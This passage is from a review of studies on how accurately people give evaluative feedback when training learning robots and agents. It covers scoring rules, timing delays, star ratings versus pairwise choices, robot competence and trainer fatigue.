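The poor results probably don't mean that some people preferred the wrong answer. Only a correct set contains all three solution cards and satisfies the rules on all four features, so any scoring rule that rewards correct cards or satisfied features, and penalizes neither, will score that set highest. But some scoring rules may be harder to learn. A network can count the satisfied features from the three chosen cards alone, but to count the correct cards it has to identify which of the eight cards form the set. Feature-based scores might therefore be easier to learn from,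 though Georgiou and colleagues don't test this explanation.

Knowing about machine learning didn't reliably help people choose a better rule. The 12 participants who said they knew it well or fairly well didn't produce significantly better networks than the other 24 (p = 0.13). Familiarity with artificial intelligence (p = 0.25) and experience of playing Set (p = 0.27) made no significant difference either. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate advantage, but its results give designers no good reason to assume that an expert's scores will be easier for a robot to learn from.

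### Partial credit can depend on history too

Georgiou and colleagues' regressions assume that a person would score an attempt the same whatever the robot had done before. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, found that this assumption can fail. They asked 243 online workers to help a learner find a target among 64 objects, which differed in six features, including shape, colour and pattern. The workers rated each choice from "very bad" (−2) to "very good" (2).

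The learner's first choice had nothing in common with the target. Its second had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. On the fourth choice, the researchers split the workers into three groups. In every group, the learner chose an object that matched the target on exactly two features, but which two differed between groups.

| Features that matched on the fourth choice | Average rating |
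|---|---|
| Shape and one new feature | −0.27 |
| Colour and one new feature | −0.93 |
| Two new features | −1.32 |

A trainer who only counted matching features would have rated all three learners the same. Sarin and Cushman suggest that people want to establish what the learner has understood before moving on to something new, so they prefer it to keep features it has already got right. A simpler explanation, that people punish a learner for giving up correct features, could account for the harshest rating, because that learner had abandoned both of the features it had right. It doesn't explain the gap between the other two groups, whose learners had each kept one correct feature and lost one. The shape had been right for two turns and the colour for only one, so people seem to have cared how established the feature was.

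### Inconsistent, or following another rule?

An inconsistent trainer gives different feedback to the same action for no task-related reason. A consistent trainer who follows another rule also gives different feedback, but researchers can predict it once they know what she is responding to. An error rate can't distinguish the two, as the invented labels below show. Cora and Dan each judge the same detour four times.

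| What the dog had been doing before | Cora | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Running through the green squares | good | good |
| Running through the green squares | good | bad |
| Taking the shortest route | bad | good |
| Taking the shortest route | bad | bad |

Both trainers gave two "good" labels and two "bad" ones, so they would have the same error rate under any fixed answer key. But only Cora's labels follow the dog's history. Four labels are too few to be sure, because someone pressing at random would produce her exact pattern one time in 16. If she kept to that pattern over 20 labels, chance would be a very poor explanation.

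To tell such trainers apart, researchers need to repeat the same action both after the same history and after different ones. A trainer who changes her label only when the history differs is probably judging progress, while one who changes it even when the history is the same is probably undecided or making a mistake. Yu and colleagues' repeated clips can't separate these explanations, because workers had always seen more of the robot by the second viewing.

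To test for partial credit, researchers should show a trainer failures that are good in different ways, as Georgiou and colleagues did, and fit a scoring rule to some of her answers. If the rule also predicts the rest of her answers, she is probably following a similar rule. A poor prediction is harder to interpret, because she may be inconsistent or the researchers may have missed the factor she cares about.

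*Pref-GUIDE* treats trainers' varying scores for near-identical moments in the same run as strong evidence of inconsistency. But similar moments can follow different events, so the scores alone don't establish that the trainers were inconsistent. For example, a trainer might reward a player for entering a room the first time and punish it for returning to the same empty room later.

Georgiou and colleagues' data could already show whether people's scores depend on progress. On two boards, the robot's first attempt had no correct cards but satisfied the rules on three features. On another board, it made an equivalent attempt only after two attempts that each included correct cards. If people scored the later attempt lower, they may have been marking the robot down for moving away from the answer. The robot's first three attempts on the practice board were equally bad by both measures, so falling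 scores there would suggest that people lose patience with repeated failure. Georgiou and colleagues don't report either comparison.

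## How accuracy changes with the task, the robot and the type of feedback

A trainer's feedback depends on her scoring rule, what the interface lets her express, how well the robot performs and how long she has been training it. To measure the effect of each, researchers have to change one and keep the rest the same. Several have tried, but only two of the experiments below counted people's mistakes.

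### Judging the last move or recommending the next

*Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) compared people who judged a learner's past actions with people who told it what to do next. Twenty university students helped a simulated car get out of a valley. In this standard test, which Knox and Stone had also used for TAMER, the car's engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed.

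Ten students approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and the other ten recommended accelerating left or right. Both groups had half a second to respond to each step and could also do nothing.

The reference policy is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving. The researchers explained the solution to all participants beforehand. They measured accuracy as the share of the advice given that agreed with this policy, so silence didn't count as an error. The 2020 paper shows the averages only in graphs, but the same team gives the numbers in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

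| | Judged the last action | Recommended the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Advice that was accurate | 48.5% | 94.9% |
| Steps on which people gave advice | 26.9% | 47.3% |

The gap in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance (t = 14.6), even with only ten people in each group. The exact rates are less certain, because each person trained the car for only one episode and gave advice on about nine steps on average.

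The evidence for a difference in how often people gave advice is weaker (p = 0.11). Bignold and colleagues call the difference significant, but they used a threshold of 0.1146 instead of the usual 0.05. One of their other comparisons has a p-value of exactly 0.1146, which suggests they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

The judges did slightly worse than chance. They don't seem to have misunderstood the task, since before starting they rated their understanding of it a little higher than the recommenders did.

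### Half a second may be too short to judge a move

Bignold and colleagues suspect that many presses came too late. A late recommendation is usually still correct, because the car should keep accelerating the same way for many steps. If the car travels 20 steps before turning round, someone who is always one step late will be wrong on 5% of steps, which is about the error rate the researchers measured for recommenders.

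A late judgement is much more likely to be wrong, because an untrained learner's next action often differs from the one being judged. On average, 66% of a judge's presses were positive. Suppose that every press landed on an action unrelated to the one the judge meant. If a third of the car's actions were correct, as they would be if it chose at random among its three options, about 45% of the labels would be right. If half were correct, 50% would be. The measured 48.5% falls between the two, so it could have come from people who judged every action correctly but pressed too late, or from people who pressed the buttons without looking at the car.

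The recommenders' mistakes favour the first explanation, because they were most common in the middle of the valley, where the correct action changes. The earlier calculation for TAMER also showed that ordinary reaction times could make 42.5% of labels wrong when actions last half a second. Researchers could test this directly by crediting every press to the previous action and recalculating the judges' accuracy. If accuracy rose sharply, delay would be the main cause.

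The two groups also watched different driving. The car always followed a recommendation, so the recommenders could make it move sensibly from the start, while the judges had to assess a car that was still acting largely at random. Recommenders could also apply the rule in advance, whereas judges had to see each action first. The car could also coast, which the reference policy never allows while the car is moving, so a judge who approved of the car coasting in the right direction would have been marked wrong.

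This controlled comparison tested two complete ways of training, so it does not isolate the effect of judgement. The task also made the right recommendation unusually easy to work out, whereas a trainer working with a robot arm that can move in five directions may recognise a bad move without knowing the best one.

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* used these averages to build "realistic" simulated trainers, and built "pessimistic" ones with half the accuracy. The pessimistic judge was therefore right only 24.2% of the time. It is worse than the realistic judge only for a learner that takes its labels at face value, as the one in the paper did. A learner that knew the judge's accuracy could reverse the labels.

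### Star ratings or a choice between two attempts

In another controlled comparison, *Interactive Robot Task Learning* (Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, 2022), 30 people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. The researchers randomly assigned people either to rate each attempt from one to five stars or to watch two attempts and choose the better one. They measured how well the robot learned, not how often people gave wrong feedback.

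The two groups also needed different learning algorithms. One updated the robot's movement after every ten star ratings, while the other updated it after every choice between two attempts. To check whether the algorithms explained the results, the researchers ran both algorithms again with cameras that measured the ball's distance from the cup.

| Source of feedback | Attempt with the first catch, on average | Share of attempts that were catches |
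|---|---|---|
| People, stars | 36.0 | 18% |
| People, choice of two | 18.9 | 30% |
| Cameras, algorithm for stars | 24.1 | 25% |
| Cameras, algorithm for choices | 27.9 | 19% |

When feedback came from people, the robot did significantly better on both measures if it learned from choices between attempts rather than star ratings. When feedback came from cameras, it caught the ball significantly more often with the star-rating algorithm, but the difference in first catches wasn't significant. Hindemith and colleagues conclude that people are better at comparing attempts than at rating them.

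The control experiment doesn't fully support this, because the cameras gave the first algorithm exact distances instead of stars. If ten attempts missed by between 11 and 20 centimetres, a person could reasonably give them all one star, and the robot would learn nothing about which was closest. With exact distances, it could rank all ten. Star ratings may therefore do worse partly because they have only five levels, even if people use them accurately. Converting the camera distances to five levels would have tested this.

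People also changed what the stars meant. Many (ten according to the paper's text, six according to a table) gave five stars for a near miss at first, then reserved five stars for catches once the robot had succeeded. If the first catch came in the middle of a batch of ten, an earlier near miss could have the same rating as the catch, and the robot would treat them as equally good. Two people said they gave higher ratings to motivate the robot.

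Nine people who gave star ratings and ten who chose between two movements thought they had made mistakes, so choosing doesn't seem to have felt more reliable. Several of those who chose said the two movements were too similar or hard to judge. Picking the slightly worse of two almost identical movements is an error, but it has very little effect on what the robot learns. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the two methods (p = 0.7), so the better results didn't depend on people finding the job easier.

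### Comparing error rates across tasks

The error rate of 51.5% for people judging the car is about six times the volunteers' rate for the virtual dog and 15 times the paid workers'. All three rates leave out the times when people gave no feedback, but they come from unrelated studies that differed in much more than the task. The car's rule is about as simple as the dog's. The most obvious difference is pace: the dog's trainers had two seconds per move, and the car's had half a second.

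Training the same learner at both speeds would show how much the pace matters. Bignold and colleagues let participants change the half-second window by 25%, but the longer window would still be only about 0.63 seconds. The people who chose it might also have differed from the others in other ways.

Changing the task also affected people's feedback in the studies by Bachiller and colleagues and by Sahni and colleagues, but neither study measured error rates.

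### Supervising a good robot and a bad one

People also make different mistakes with a robot that usually succeeds than with one that usually fails. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people who supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes. If the arm seemed about to fail, they could take hold of it and guide it to the right place.

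Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of its 64 attempts for half of the participants and 75% for the other half. The researchers told everyone that the arm was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the arm followed planned paths and everyone received the full payment.

The next table shows how often people did not correct an attempt that would have failed, and how often they corrected one that would have succeeded. The numbers of attempts are calculated from the published rates.

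| | Poor robot (25% success) | Good robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections, as a share of failures | 11.3% (5.4 of 48) | 2.8% (0.4 of 16) |
| Unneeded corrections, as a share of successes | 2.0% (0.3 of 16) | 9.8% (4.7 of 48) |
| All wrong decisions, as a share of attempts | 9.0% (5.7 of 64) | 8.1% (5.2 of 64) |

Both differences between the robots are statistically significant and the opposite of what Wang and colleagues predicted. They expected people to trust the good robot too much and the poor one too little. But the overall error rate is almost the same for the two robots, so someone who saw only that figure could conclude that the robot's ability made no difference.

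Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a good robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. The timing of the corrections fits this: when the arm moved in a direct or deliberately clear way, people stopped the good robot with about 15% of its path left, but waited until the poor robot had less than 5% left. An early correction is more likely to be unnecessary because it isn't yet clear where the arm is going, but someone who waits until the last moment may be too late to correct it. MacGlashan and colleagues also found that people were more lenient towards a dog that had been performing badly, although their workers were scoring its progress.

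Tiredness was probably not the main cause of the missed corrections, even though people had to push the poorly performing robot's arm into place far more often. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095), whereas we would expect tiredness to increase misses over time.

The robot's style of movement had no significant effect on either kind of mistake. Each person saw efficient movements, exaggerated movements that made the goal clear early, or movements that hid the goal by first heading elsewhere. With only ten people for each combination of ability and style, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

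The results also affect how a learner should interpret silence. The rates in the table imply that about 26% of the attempts people left uncorrected would have failed with the poor robot, but only 1% with the good one. A good robot could therefore safely treat silence as approval, but a poor robot that did so would often copy its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues recommend the reverse, because they report that failures made up 4.1% of uncorrected attempts with the poor robot and 7.1% with the good one. These figures are inconsistent with their own rates of missed and unneeded corrections, so at least one set must contain an error or use a different definition.

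These rates come from a controlled comparison, but they can't be used as estimates of ε for evaluative feedback, because physically correcting a robot differs from marking its actions good or bad. A supervisor making a physical correction has to predict a failure and use force to prevent it, and the correction also shows the robot where to go. A trainer with two buttons can wait for the result and respond with almost no effort.

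### Mistakes change the feedback people choose

A robot's mistakes can also change what kind of feedback people give. For *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed online participants six recorded videos of a robot arm making a salad. In four of them the arm made a mistake, such as spilling onions or adding dishwasher pods. The comparison was controlled, since everyone saw both successes and failures and the order varied between participants. The researchers measured how detailed people's feedback was and how long they spent on it, but not how accurate it was.

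One group of 32 people could mark behaviour as good or bad, or tell the robot arm which movement to make. They tended to evaluate successes and give instructions after failures. They also spent longer on failures and applied that feedback to a shorter part of the video. Another 30 people typed comments. They wrote more about failures and chose somewhat shorter parts of the video for them, but didn't spend significantly longer on failures.

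This switch from evaluation to instruction can distort an error rate. Suppose a trainer watches ten successes and ten failures and misjudges one of each. If she labels all 20 as good or bad, her error rate is 10%. If she replaces six of her nine correct "bad" labels with instructions, only 14 labels remain and two of them are wrong, so her error rate rises to 14% although her judgement hasn't changed.

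Segment length affects credit assignment. If the arm spills onions in the last two seconds of a 20-second video, a learner that applies a "bad" label to the whole video will also penalise 18 seconds of acceptable movement. Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues avoided this by letting people mark where their feedback began and ended.

The dishwasher pods were an exception, because more people marked them "bad" than the other mistakes. One participant said the arm seemed not to understand a concept, which would be "hard to teach using a series of instructions". People may therefore choose an evaluation because it suits the mistake, even when they have a more detailed option.

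The way a robot moves before it acts can change the timing of feedback too. *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher* (2020) compares sessions in which a robot behaved mechanically with sessions in which it looked towards its choice before pointing. In the mechanical sessions, people's joystick feedback began, on average, about halfway through the pointing, but when the robot looked first, feedback began during the look. A learner that credits feedback only to completed actions would assign these early responses to the robot's previous action.

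People also gave some negative feedback when the robot moved hesitantly but took the right action, though they gave more when the action was wrong. The researchers think people were responding to a robot that seemed to need help. If feedback is scored only by whether the action was right, this negative feedback counts as a mistake, but it may have been a reasonable response to the hesitation.

### Practice, fatigue and fading reactions

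Trainers may become more accurate with practice or less accurate as they tire, and both can happen in one session. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the two halves suggests that practice affected missed corrections more than fatigue did, perhaps because people learned what the arm could do. They made the comparison after the experiment, and it doesn't show what would happen in a much longer session.

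In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) studied how people's facial reactions changed over time, but did not analyse the accuracy of their feedback. In the first dataset, 72 people played six games of Space Invaders with the humanoid robot Nao and pressed keys to help it become a better teammate. In the second, 40 people reacted to the robot photographer Shutter. Software measured the movement of their facial muscles.

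Nao sometimes moved its spaceship to the participant's side of the screen to help. People's faces were more expressive during these visits in games three and four than in games five and six. However, Nao visited three times per game in games three and four, and only once per game in games five and six, after it had destroyed all the enemies on its own side. People may have been getting used to the robot or reacting to less useful help. Nao's strategy was the same in games three and four, so it is fairer to compare its first visit in game three with its third in game four. Expressions were significantly weaker at the later visit.

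With the photographer, people's expressions also faded slightly over 24 robot actions, although the correlation was weak. But people became more expressive over the four actions before each photograph. A robot that learns from faces could therefore mistake a familiar user's mild reaction for indifference, or the build-up to a photograph for growing approval.

These changes within the same people are not a controlled test of fatigue, and a less expressive face doesn't mean worse judgement. The Nao data include key presses and the state of the game, so researchers could check whether people also pressed the keys less often as their expressions faded. Measuring accuracy would be harder, because two people can reasonably disagree about whether a teammate's help was welcome.

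The evidence on expertise is also indirect. Bignold and colleagues recruited only people without machine learning experience, so their study can't show whether experts would have judged the car more accurately. The virtual-dog studies don't answer this question either, and Georgiou and colleagues compared people by experience but didn't measure how accurate their scores were. To isolate the effect of expertise, researchers would need to show experts and beginners the same recorded actions at the same pace and compare their labels with the same reference policy. Repeating some actions later in the session would also show whether either group's accuracy changed with practice or fatigue.
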